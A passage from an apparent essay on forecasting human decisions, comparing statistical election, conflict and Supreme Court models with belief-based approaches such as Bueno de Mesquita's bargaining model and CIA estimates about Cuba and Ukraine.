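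Lower turnout changes the result only if one side loses more votes than the other. In the game, the effect was much the same for the leading and trailing teams. Westwood and colleagues argue that real elections may differ, because in 2016 probabilistic forecasts were more prominent in media with liberal audiences and so may have discouraged more of Hillary Clinton's supporters than Donald Trump's.

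For a rough upper limit, suppose that only the leader's supporters react, and as strongly as participants did in the game. Suppose also that she would get 52% of the vote without a published forecast, and that the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of two points. Her chance of winning is then 84%. But if the forecaster publishes that figure, her supporters' turnout falls by about 5.8%, her vote share drops to 50.5%, and her chance of winning falls to 60%. A published forecast of about 71% would match her actual chance of winning. Near that point, raising the forecast by one point lowers her actual chance by about three-quarters of a point, so the reaction is just weak enough for refitting to converge. The small change in turnout has a large effect because the chance of winning is very sensitive to vote share in a close race.

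A $1 vote in an online game is a poor proxy for waiting an hour to vote, and the evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite research on French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. Exit polls are much closer to a final result than forecasts are, so this drop probably overstates the effect of forecasts on turnout. A research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review describes the opposite pattern, in which early rankings of candidates gave frontrunners sizable and lasting advantages, though rankings are not forecasts either.

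Forecasts also affect markets. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues show that the Republicans' price on the prediction market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that US government bond yields jumped by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Most people had already voted, so the error had little chance of affecting the election result. A forecaster who saw the model and the market agree that evening might have mistaken them for independent evidence.

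If prices can affect voters, some people have a reason to distort them. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that as public trust in prediction markets grows, wealthy partisans stand to gain more by pushing up their candidate's price to keep up donations, morale or turnout. Without such manipulation, a market may reach a fixed point on its own, meaning a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) model a market whose price influences the event, and find that the price settles close to a fixed point when each trader is small relative to the market.

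### Forecasts that change nothing

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect on events. A pollster who locks a forecast in a drawer should write 52%, because nobody will react to it. The same is roughly true of anyone whose forecasts few people read. Such a forecaster may still need to allow for reactions to other people's forecasts, but those forecasts are already public and can go into a statistical model like any other data.

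But keeping a forecast secret does not always make it private in this sense. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will probably default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The borrower reacts to the interest rate and doesn't need to know about the prediction. Similarly, if Badenoch's advisers tell her in confidence that an early election is likely, and she makes a pact with Reform as a result, their forecast may change Burnham's decision even if he never learns of the forecast.

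## Statistical forecasts of elections, wars and court rulings

Statisticians have forecast elections, wars and court rulings for decades from a handful of recorded facts, with no theory of what anyone involved is thinking. Most of these forecasts do better than a blind guess, though sometimes only slightly, so it is possible to forecast people's behavior with some accuracy without representing their beliefs.

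### A presidential election from three numbers

The political scientist Alan Abramowitz forecasts American presidential elections with an equation he calls the Time for Change model. Abramowitz (2016) uses it to predict how the party that holds the White House will do in the two-party vote, which leaves out everyone but Democrats and Republicans. He fitted it to the 17 elections from 1948 to 2012. With rounded coefficients, it is

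V = 47.3 + 0.11A + 0.54G + 4.4F

V is the party's percentage of the vote. A is the president's approval rating minus the disapproval rating in early summer, and G is the annualized growth rate of the economy in the second quarter. F is 1 if the party has held the White House for only one term and 0 if it has held it for longer. The formula includes F because voters seem to tire of a party after eight years.

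In the summer of 2016, Barack Obama's net approval was +6, growth was 1.2%, and the Democrats had been in office for two terms:

V = 47.3 + 0.11 × 6 + 0.54 × 1.2 + 0 = 48.6

The model therefore predicted that Hillary Clinton would win 48.6% of the two-party vote and Donald Trump 51.4%. Clinton won 51.1%, so the forecast was off by 2.5 points and had the wrong popular-vote winner. Trump won the presidency through the Electoral College, but the model is meant to predict the popular vote.

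The Time for Change model did not do much better in 2024. *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election* (Abramowitz, 2024) used a net approval of −18 for Joe Biden, economic growth of 2.8% and one Democratic term to predict that Kamala Harris would win the popular vote by 2.6 points. Vote totals from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) show that she lost the two-party vote by 1.5 points. The table compares the model's errors with the errors from predicting a tie every time.

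| Election | Forecast for the party in office | Result | Model's miss, in points | Miss from predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 2012 (average of seven) | | | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2016 | 48.6% | 51.1% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | None | 47.7% | | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 51.3% | 49.2% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Abramowitz's model missed by an average of 2.2 points in the nine elections it forecast, while predicting a tie each time would have missed by about 2.35. His 2024 article gives an average error equivalent to 1.5 points of vote share, but that is for the same elections he used to fit the equation. The model did correctly predict the popular-vote winner in all seven elections from 1988 to 2012. But its average error is so close to that of predicting a tie that it is weak evidence that forecasters can ignore what voters think.

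The model also relies partly on what voters think, since approval ratings measure beliefs. Some forecasters have left out public opinion and used only economic and political conditions, but Graefe (2024) reports in *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* that such models have become rare because they are less accurate. He found only one for 2024, by the economist Ray Fair.

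### Asking voters who will win

Pollsters usually ask people whom they intend to vote for. A few also ask who they think will win, and the answers to that question are better forecasts. *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections* (Graefe) reports that most respondents correctly named the next president in 193 of 217 surveys between 1932 and 2012. The average error of forecasts based on these answers was 51% lower than that of intention polls published on the same day. *Asking voters who they think will win* (Graefe, 2014) reports that these forecasts also beat prediction markets, experts and statistical models over the last 100 days of the seven elections from 1988 to 2012, although PollyVote's *Citizen forecasts* puts the gain over prediction markets at only 6%.

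To turn the answers into a vote share, PollyVote, the forecasting project that Graefe works on, uses the equation

V = 41.4 + 15.9E

where E is the fraction of respondents who expect the party in office to win. If 60% of them expect it to win, the forecast is 50.9% of the vote. If all of them do, it is only 57.3%, because even a candidate whom everyone expects to win rarely gets much more than that.

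Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared whom respondents expected to win their state with whom they intended to vote for, using surveys that asked the same people both questions. Across 345 state contests in presidential elections, the candidate most respondents expected to win did so 80.9% of the time, and the candidate most respondents intended to vote for won 69.3% of the time. These were different candidates in 76 contests, and the expected winner won 58 of those.

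Rothschild and Wolfers argue that people know something about how their friends and families will vote, so when asked who will win, they answer as if each of them had polled twenty friends. Suppose 55% of a state's voters support the eventual winner. A voter's own intention then matches the result 55% of the time. If she instead names whichever candidate has a majority among herself and twenty randomly chosen friends, she is right about 68% of the time. These figures are close to the averages Rothschild and Wolfers found in national surveys, in which 56.7% of respondents intended to vote for the winner and 68.5% expected that candidate to win.

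The state comparison probably overstates the advantage of the expectation question, since that advantage is largest in small samples and the average state had only 38 respondents. But in much larger British data, covering 449 months between 1950 and 2017, Stegmaier, Lewis-Beck and a colleague found that expectations also predicted both the winning party and the parties' seats better than intentions did.

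Forecasts based on people's expectations can also be wrong. In 2020, one overestimated Trump's total by 114 electoral votes. Abramowitz, reviewing that year's forecasts for Sabato's Crystal Ball (2020), suggests that respondents assumed a sitting president would be re-elected.

A month before the 2024 election, Graefe collected forecasts made by many methods. Harris went on to win 49.2% of the two-party vote.

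| Method | Forecast for Harris | Miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Betting markets and other crowds | 52.2% | 3.0 |
| Experts | 52.0% | 2.8 |
| Polls of voting intention | 51.5% | 2.3 |
| Time for Change model | 51.3% | 2.1 |
| Simple rules such as predicting a tie | 49.9% | 0.7 |
| Polls of voters' expectations | 49.5% | 0.3 |
| Fair's model, with no opinion data | 49.3% | 0.1 |

Fair's model came closest, but one election isn't enough to show which method is best, because with this many forecasts, some will be nearly perfect by luck. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* (2024) describes a model based on presidential approval and the economy in each state. 100 days before the vote, it gave Harris a 25% chance of winning. It correctly predicted that she would get 226 electoral votes, while other models in Graefe's collection predicted between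 168 and 318.

The longer record is better evidence. From 2004 to 2020, expectation surveys missed by 1.2 points on average over the last 100 days of the campaign, while predicting a tie would have missed by about 2.1. Graefe's Issues and Leaders model, which also relies heavily on recorded opinion, did well in 2024. It uses polls about which candidate voters trust on each issue and which they consider the stronger leader. *How a new forecasting model accurately predicted the outcome* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the model's average error over the last 100 days was 0.65 points.

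This is good evidence that data on beliefs improves election forecasts. It does not show that a forecaster must infer beliefs, because pollsters had already recorded the beliefs used here. People who answer the expectation question may be inferring what their friends think or just remembering what their friends told them. Either way, the forecaster only has to count the answers and put them into an equation.

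Experts can think about what voters want and how they will react to events, but this doesn't seem to help them much. In *Predicting elections*, Graefe (2018) examined 452 expert forecasts of the four presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. In 62% of them, the expert was right about whether the polls were too high or too low for a candidate. But the typical expert's error was 7% larger than that of a simple average of the polls on the same day, which suggests that experts often adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

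### Old wars and new ones

Forecasters can poll voters, but leaders rarely disclose that they are about to start a war, so models of conflict rely mostly on facts about countries. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presented a model that distinguished countries about to experience a civil war or a collapse of democracy from countries that stayed stable, two years ahead and with over 80% accuracy, on data from 1955 to 2003. The model used only four variables: the type of political system, infant mortality, whether many neighboring countries were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. The riskiest political system was a partial democracy split into hostile factions.

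When an event is rare, most of the cases flagged by a model with 80% accuracy will be false alarms. Suppose that 2% of countries become unstable in a given year, and that a model correctly classifies 80% of those and 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 countries, it would flag 16 of the 20 that become unstable, along with 196 of the 980 that don't. A flagged country would have only a 7.5% chance of instability. That is 15 times the risk of a country that the model did not flag, so the model would help an aid agency decide where to look. But its Brier score would be 0.0188, only slightly better than the 0.0196 from forecasting 2% for every country.

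The model has also become less reliable. *The Future is a Moving Target* tested it on other periods and found that its predictive power varied a lot over time. It peaked between 1995 and 2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to check it on new data.

The VIEWS project, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts how many people will die in armed conflicts each month and holds forecasting contests for other teams. In an earlier contest, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths. In the latest, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), they assigned probabilities to a range of possible death tolls for every country and month from July 2024 to June 2025. The teams submitted their forecasts before July 2024, so they could not fit their models to the outcomes.

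The main score in the contest extends the idea of a simple miss to a forecast with several possible values:

score = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual number of deaths, and X and X′ are two numbers drawn independently from the forecast. Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the actual number. The second term offsets the penalty that the first would put on a forecast that is spread out because the outcome is uncertain. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the distance between that number and y.

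The teams had to beat some simple benchmarks. One predicted no deaths anywhere. Another took a country's monthly death tolls from the past year and treated each as equally likely for the next month. That works well in a long war, because if between 300 and 500 people have died every month for a year, the next month's toll will probably be in that range too.

In a peaceful country, the same benchmark is based only on months with no deaths, yet it is still hard to beat. If a country has a 2% chance each month of a war that would kill 400 people in its first month, the benchmark always predicts no deaths. It scores 0 in peaceful months and 400 if war breaks out, or 8 on average. A forecaster who knows the risk exactly, and gives a 2% chance to 400 deaths, scores 7.84 on average, an improvement of only 2%. To do much better, she would have to know which month the war will start.

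*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) sorts the months in each country's history into states such as peace and war, estimates the chance of moving from one to another, and forecasts deaths for each. In early tests, its model beat the benchmarks and was among the best entries in a forecasting competition. Models like this benefit because most countries at peace stay at peace the next month, and most countries at war stay at war. If 98% of peaceful months and 95% of months at war are followed by another like them, someone who always predicts no change will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every new war.

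Conflict history predicts continued violence well because an army that fought last month usually still has its weapons, its grievances and a commander who thinks it is worth going on. It is less useful for predicting new wars, since a country that has been at peace for thirty years has the same record whether its neighbor is friendly or secretly planning an invasion. Measures such as infant mortality help distinguish risky countries from safe ones, but they change slowly, so they are more useful for predicting where a war might start than when.

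Knowing a leader's beliefs could help a forecaster most in this gap, because little in the data reveals them. But forecasters may not be able to infer those beliefs, since a leader who hides his plans well enough to keep them out of the data may also hide them from an analyst.

### Predicting the Supreme Court

Court rulings allow a more direct comparison between statistical models and people who think about how the decision-makers reason. For each case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2002 term, Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, recorded two predictions before the argument, one from a statistical model and one from a group of legal experts. Epstein, in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*, explains that the model assumed that decisions depend mainly on politics and the facts of the case. The researchers chose appellate lawyers and legal scholars as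 the experts because many in their field believe that decisions follow from law and legal principles.

The model used six facts about each case, including the lower court it came from, the area of law, the parties, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It predicted each of the nine justices' votes with a separate decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions based on the justices' earlier votes. The first question for Sandra Day O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the model predicted that she would vote to reverse it.

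Ruger and colleagues found that the model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, while the experts predicted 59%. The Court reverses roughly two-thirds of the rulings it reviews, so the experts would probably have done better by predicting a reversal every time. The model's advantage over that strategy is much smaller than its advantage over the experts.

The experts predicted individual justices' votes slightly better than the model did, getting 68% right to the model's 67%. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking* (Martin, Quinn and Ruger, 2019) attributes the model's success at predicting outcomes largely to its better predictions for the five most conservative justices, including O'Connor. Someone who is wrong only about O'Connor in a five-to-four case gets eight votes right but the outcome wrong, while someone who is wrong about four justices in a unanimous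 case still gets the outcome right. The experts predicted most justices' votes about as well as the model did, but they did worse on the justices who decided close cases.

The forecaster clearly did well without any representation of what a judge thinks about the law. But this does not quite show that theory of mind is no help in forecasting rulings. Experts can follow a legal argument closely and still misjudge which considerations will sway O'Connor, so the study may show only that legal reasoning is a poor guide to her vote.

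A single term with one set of justices is also a small test. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman later built a model that works for any set of justices and uses only information available before each decision. Best Practice AI's *Illinois Institutes's Chicago-Kent College of Law researchers predict outcomes* puts the model's accuracy at about 70% for both cases and individual votes. The researchers tested it on nearly two centuries of decisions, and over the last hundred years it beat their best simple baseline by almost five percentage points.

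In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) writes that crowds of human forecasters had consistently beaten algorithms at predicting Supreme Court rulings. He trained a language model on 15 years of the Court's text so that it would learn the personalities, preferences and legal commitments of the sitting justices. The model correctly predicted 82% of cases and 74% of votes in the 2024 term, and it also beat the human crowds at predicting cases. If the strongest forecaster learns from what justices have written and said, it may well represent something about their views. Its accuracy alone can't show this, because a model could also learn which words tend to come before which votes.

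### A year of social trends

Social scientists have theories about why people become more polarized or more satisfied with their lives, and those theories ought to help them forecast such changes. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) tested this in two tournaments, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*. Teams received past data on trends in American society, such as political polarization, life satisfaction, racial bias and the mood of social media posts, and forecast each trend month by month for a year. The first tournament had 86 teams, and the second, held six months later with newer data, had 120.

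On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models. One model predicted the historical average, another predicted a value close to the latest one, and a third continued the past trend in a straight line. If life satisfaction had been 6.4, 6.5 and 6.9 in three successive months, these models would predict 6.6, 6.9 and 7.1 for the next month. The scientists also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public.

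Grossmann and colleagues found that forecasts were more accurate when teams had expertise in the subject, included members from several disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data. The benefit of expertise suggests that knowledge about people may help. But national averages are a hard test of such knowledge, because they rarely move much in a year and one person's change of mind tends to cancel out another's. Even someone who understood perfectly why people become dissatisfied might not predict the average much better than by repeating last month's figure.

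### When the pattern breaks

A defender of step 3 can reply that statistical models do worst at turning points, when people's beliefs are most likely to be changing. The conflict models' failure to predict new wars supports this reply. Some election forecasters also leave turning points out when they report their errors. An article from the Center for Politics gives an average error of 1.6 points for one equation, but only after setting aside an election with a "huge and unanticipated disruption". An average that excludes such an election can't show that the equation works at turning points.

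Before the 2020 election, the US economy shrank at an annualized rate of more than 30% in the second quarter because of the pandemic. In the 2016 version of Abramowitz's election-forecasting equation, that drop alone would have taken more than 16 points off Trump's share of the vote. Abramowitz did not expect voters to blame Trump for a recession that governments had caused on purpose to slow the virus, so he dropped growth from the model and used only Trump's net approval. His forecast missed by 13 electoral votes. Another forecast, which included the economy, underestimated Trump's total by 164 electoral votes.

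In this case, the forecaster correctly predicted that a pattern would break by inferring what voters believed, but he could have reached the same decision without that inference. His table for 2024 omits 2020 because growth that year was "out-of-range", or far outside the data he had used to fit the equation, and a statistician who knew nothing about voters could have noticed that. Approval ratings also already reflected how much voters blamed Trump. A simple average of the political scientists' 2020 forecasts, including the bad ones, would have been off by only five electoral votes.

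Similar reasoning gave a mixed result in 2016. Abramowitz doubted his own model because Trump was not a mainstream candidate and seemed to be running a poor campaign. He expected Trump to fall several points short of the forecast, and Trump fell 2.5 points short. But he also concluded that Clinton was a strong favorite, and she lost the election.

When statistical models fail to predict turning points, forecasters who consider people's beliefs may not do any better. A sudden war may be impossible to foresee by any method, or foreseeable only with secret information. Testing whether considering beliefs helps requires comparing statistical forecasts with forecasts based on what leaders wanted and believed, such as those from bargaining models and intelligence estimates.

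### Variables that stand in for beliefs

Another objection is that these models leave out beliefs but still depend on them, because each variable predicts the outcome only by standing in for what somebody thinks. Economic growth matters to an election because voters notice it and give the president credit. A factional democracy is dangerous partly because each side fears what the other will do with power. The direction of a lower court's ruling predicts O'Connor's vote because she has views about such rulings.

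This is probably true of many of the variables, but it doesn't justify step 3. A forecaster can use a variable, such as the troop movements in the earlier example, without considering what it indicates about anyone's beliefs. If every variable linked to a belief counted as a model of that belief, a thermometer reading would be a model of people's wish to keep warm, because it predicts how much heating they use.

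Some variables depend on the theory of mind of the people who make the data. For example, researchers judge whether a country's politics is factional by reading about its parties and leaders, and they may have to decide what those leaders are trying to do. An equation that uses their ratings doesn't repeat these judgments but still depends on them, so anyone forecasting from such ratings next year needs either the researchers or a system that can make the same judgments.

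A standard way to test whether inferred beliefs improve forecasts is to add them to a model that already has the other variables and compare its accuracy on new cases with and without them. For conflict, analysts could estimate each month how likely each government thinks it would be to win a war, and VIEWS could score its forecasts with and without those estimates. Most months would be peaceful and make little difference to the scores, so the test would need to run long enough to include a good number of new wars.

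## Forecasts built from what decision-makers want and believe

Since the early 1980s, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has forecast policy decisions by listing everyone who can influence them and calculating how they will pressure each other. Intelligence analysts do something similar without equations when they try to see a situation as a foreign leader does. If step 3 is right, both approaches should beat methods that leave out what the people involved believe, especially at the turning points that statistical models miss.

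### Three parties and a carbon tax

Bueno de Mesquita's original method needs three scores for each actor, usually from experts on the subject (*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, 2011). They are its position on a scale of possible outcomes, its potential influence over the others, and its salience, meaning how much priority it gives the issue. If three coalition parties were negotiating a carbon tax of between 0 and 100 euros a ton, each party's position would be the tax it advocates.

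| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 0 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Liberals | 40 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Greens | 100 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |

These scores already give two simple forecasts. For the weighted median, the forecaster moves up the scale until the parties passed so far hold half of the total weight, which is 46 out of 92. The Farmers fall just short with 45, so the median is the Liberals' position, 40. The weighted mean is

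(45 × 0 + 15 × 40 + 32 × 100) / 92 = 41.3

Both forecasts use what the parties want, but neither uses what they believe about each other.

The full model works out which parties would challenge which. Bueno de Mesquita has not published the code, which his former firm owns, but *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reconstructs the original version from his papers. In a contest between two parties, every party supports the closer position, with a force equal to its weight times how much closer that position is. When the Farmers face the Greens, the Farmers contribute 45 × 100 = 4,500 to their own side. The Liberals are 40 from the Farmers and 60 from the Greens, so they add 15 × 20 = 300 to the Farmers' side. The Greens contribute 32 × 100 = 3,200 to their own side, so the Farmers' chance of winning is 4,800 / 8,000 = 60%.

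Each party then calculates what it would gain by making a challenge. If parties are neutral about risk and expect nothing to change unless they act, the formula simplifies to

gain = 2d × [1 − 2s(1 − P)]

where d is the distance between the two parties as a fraction of the scale, P is the challenger's chance of winning, and s is the rival's salience. The model treats s as the probability that the rival fights back, so a party that cares little about the issue is easy to push around.

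| Challenge | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers against Greens | 60% | 0.72 |
| Greens against Farmers | 40% | −0.16 |
| Farmers against Liberals | 49% | 0.39 |
| Liberals against Farmers | 51% | 0.10 |
| Liberals against Greens | 65% | 0.53 |
| Greens against Liberals | 35% | 0.42 |

The Greens expect to lose by challenging the Farmers, who expect to gain by challenging them. The Greens therefore offer a compromise and move by 100 × 0.16 / 0.72 = 22 points, to 78. The Farmers and Liberals would each gain from challenging the other, but the Farmers would gain more, so the Liberals give way and move to 0. The Liberals also have an advantage over the Greens, but the Greens accept the demand that moves them least. After one round, the weighted median has fallen from 40 to 0 and the weighted mean from 41.3 to 27. The model then repeats the process from the new positions.

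The parties' beliefs about each other produced that change, but the model derives those beliefs from the same scores that the simple forecasts use. Like any inferred beliefs, they add no new information. Working them out may still help, because nobody could do the calculation in their head.

Bueno de Mesquita's newer model gives beliefs a larger role. Each player is unsure whether a rival would rather coerce (a hawk) or compromise (a dove), and whether it would retaliate or give in under pressure. Players start by giving each possibility a 50% chance and update these beliefs as the game goes on. The experts also supply a fourth score, resolve, which measures how strongly each actor prefers holding its position to reaching a deal. Bueno de Mesquita reports that his forecasts got worse when he removed the players' uncertainty about each other. That is the right kind of test for step 3, but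 he mentions it only in a footnote and gives no figures.

### The 90% claim

A Hoover Institution article quotes former CIA analyst Stanley Feder as saying that the agency tested the original model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and found it accurate 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita cites the same rate for more than 1,700 cases but acknowledges that most of the reported assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

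The forecasting researcher Kesten Green pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the scores were also right about 90% of the time in Feder's 1995 evaluation. Bueno de Mesquita replies that this figure counts any forecast that pointed in the right direction. Feder also counted "bull's-eyes", forecasts that were exactly right. The model was exactly right about 60% of the time and the analysts about half as often, and when the two disagreed, the model was right.

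The difference in bull's-eyes is more impressive than the 90% figure, but it doesn't show that modeling beliefs caused the improvement. To test that, Feder would have needed to report how often the weighted median of the same scores hit the bull's-eye. The analysts may have understood each actor well and erred only in combining their judgments in their heads, as election experts do when they adjust the polls in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In that case, simple arithmetic might have helped them as much as game theory. Predicting no change in policy might also have done well.

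In one published example, ten European governments were negotiating how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars, and their positions ranged from four to ten years. The model predicted 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks dragged on, and the governments settled on 8.83. From the scores that Scholz and colleagues reprint, the weighted mean of the positions is 7.4 years and the weighted median is 7. The full model was clearly more accurate than either, but this is one case, and Bueno de Mesquita chose it to illustrate his method.

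Scholz and colleagues ran their reconstruction on the same negotiation. It gave 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The forecast never settled, so its accuracy depended on when the calculation stopped. They matched the general pattern of two of his published graphs, and matched a third only by assuming he had labeled it with the wrong country. They could not reproduce the results of a 1997 paper. Their results also changed a lot with one arbitrary setting, the probability that a rival stays put if nobody challenges it. Some of these problems may come from their reconstruction, but outsiders cannot check this without the original code.

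Bueno de Mesquita's most famous success is a 1984 forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iranian politics after Ayatollah Khomeini, with Khamenei slightly ahead. In 1989 Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani president. Later accounts describe Rafsanjani as obscure at the time of the forecast and stress that Khomeini had chosen a different successor, Hussein Ali Montazeri. *Criticism of Bueno de Mesquita's Theories* (2011) checks this story against the original paper. The experts whose scores went into the model had given Rafsanjani's group an influence of 11.3 out of 100, Khamenei 10.7 and Montazeri 0.1. In 1982 the *New York Times* had already reported that most politicians in Tehran expected all three to share power and that Rafsanjani was considered the most able. The experts' scores therefore contained most of the forecast, though the model may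 have added something by putting Khamenei ahead despite his slightly lower score.

### A simple compromise against the bargaining models

*The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman and colleagues, 2006) reports a larger test, which compared many models of how governments bargain over EU laws, using the same expert scores for 162 disputed issues. Achen, one of the book's editors, found that the weighted mean did at least as well as any of the more complex models. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita concedes that alternatives did better than his model in this test, although his had done best in a smaller one in 1994.

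He then ran his newer model on the same issues, and on nine others for which he had scores for resolve. The table shows the average forecast error on a scale of 0 to 100, with all governments treated as equally influential.

| Forecast | All 162 issues | 37 issues with no existing policy | Nine other issues, with resolve scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 22.5 | 19.4 | 11.8 |
| Weighted median | 28.2 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
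| Original model | 30.2 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| Newer model | 22.8 | 16.9 | 8.9 |

The original model, which simulates what each government expects from a confrontation, did worse than the weighted mean in every comparison. The newer model roughly tied with the weighted mean across all 162 issues. On the 99 issues where the two gave different forecasts, a regression that selected the most useful predictors kept only the weighted mean.

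If the simpler formula predicts better, modeling what the governments believed about each other added nothing useful to the data on their positions, influence and salience. The formula still takes account of what the governments want, because the weighted mean minimizes the total of weight × (distance from position)². By that measure, it is the compromise that leaves them least dissatisfied. The EU results suggest that a forecaster should know what decision-makers want, which governments often say openly. The results count against the claim that a forecaster must also represent what each government thinks the others will do.

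The complex models might also have lost because their theory was wrong. Schneider, Finke and Bailer, in *Bargaining power in the European Union*, tested other bargaining models on the same data. Their best one adds salience to the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over having no deal. According to Bueno de Mesquita, its average error was 19.5 points, three points lower than the weighted mean's. A theory of bargaining can therefore improve the forecast slightly even if it doesn't simulate what the participants believe about each other.

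Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is an unfair test because its members negotiate constantly and trade favors, whereas he designed his models for situations where actors can coerce each other. He expected harder bargaining on the 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on, and on those issues the newer model was 2.5 points better than the weighted mean. His argument is reasonable, but a study of harder negotiations partly contradicts it. *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* covers reforms between 1997 and 2013, when failing to agree would have been very damaging, and again finds the compromise formula accurate and robust. A model based on the EU's formal procedures also did well once it accounted for that damage, but it was more sensitive to errors in the scores.

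The best evidence for step 3 is in the last column, where the newer model had the resolve scores it was designed for. When Bueno de Mesquita gave every government the same resolve, the model's average error on those nine issues rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice that of the weighted mean. Resolve scores are experts' judgments of how much each government wants a deal, and they seem to have made the model much more accurate. But nine issues are too few to be confident, and the weighted mean did not use the resolve scores. A fairer test would also include a simple formula that gives more weight to governments unwilling to compromise.

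### Missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was sending weapons to Cuba to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack, and that the Soviets were unlikely to put nuclear missiles there. Photographs taken on 14 October showed the missile sites. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts the estimate among the greatest blunders of its kind in American intelligence history.

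Kent (1964), who headed the board that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. He argued that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles. A later investigation found only eight reports, out of more than a thousand, that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of them were strong enough to make the analysts reconsider, but none had arrived by 19 September. The analysts therefore had to infer what Soviet leaders intended. They reasoned that the leaders wanted to keep Castro in power, knew how angry Americans were about Cuba, and would not risk provoking an invasion.

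The analysts were right about what Moscow wanted but wrong about what it believed. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) writes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, expected that the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles were operational. The same wish to protect Castro therefore led him to deploy the missiles, which the analysts had ruled out.

Smith connects the error to mirror-imaging, the assumption that other people reason as we do. In his view, the analysts' model of a Soviet leader was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. Nobody checked whether Khrushchev understood it. Kent knew of this danger. He wrote that the first rule of estimating is to see the world through the other man's eyes, and that critics who told him so were telling him something basic to his work. But he explained that the analysts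 missed the decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

Trying harder to think like the enemy does not necessarily fix this. Kent describes an intelligence service that asked a group, including former Communists, to play the Kremlin's staff. They produced flawless Marxist solutions that Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored. Even in hindsight, it is unclear what Khrushchev believed when he sent missiles to Cuba, because either of two beliefs could explain the decision. Kent suggested that he thought American resolve was weakening. Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says that he saw the United States as aggressive and feared it would invade Cuba.

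However, the analysts noted in the estimate that putting missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with past Soviet practice, so a forecaster who relied only on base rates would have been just as wrong. CIA director John McCone also judged Soviet intentions, and he had correctly believed since August that the Soviets would take the risk.

### Two forecasts about Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, forecasters had to predict both whether Vladimir Putin would attack and what would happen if he did. The American government was right about the first. In early December 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had found Russia planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and on 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

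French intelligence doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. After the invasion, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that his services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly expected Putin to see it too.

Many American officials then misjudged the war itself. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. In March, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Scott Berrier, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment on my part." He had also been judging the minds of people, millions of Ukrainians who had not yet had to decide whether to resist.

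Putin's decision depended on how he thought the war would go, so a forecaster could expect a disastrous war and still expect him to start it. A forecaster who correctly predicted the fighting could even make a worse forecast of his decision by assuming that Putin expected the same outcome. This is a strong reason to estimate a leader's beliefs separately from the facts.

Suppose that a leader who knows a war will go badly attacks 5% of the time, that one who wrongly expects an easy victory attacks 80% of the time, and that one leader in three makes this mistake. Overall, 30% of leaders attack, so a forecaster who doesn't separate the two groups would give every leader a 30% chance of attacking.

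| How the forecaster reasons | Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
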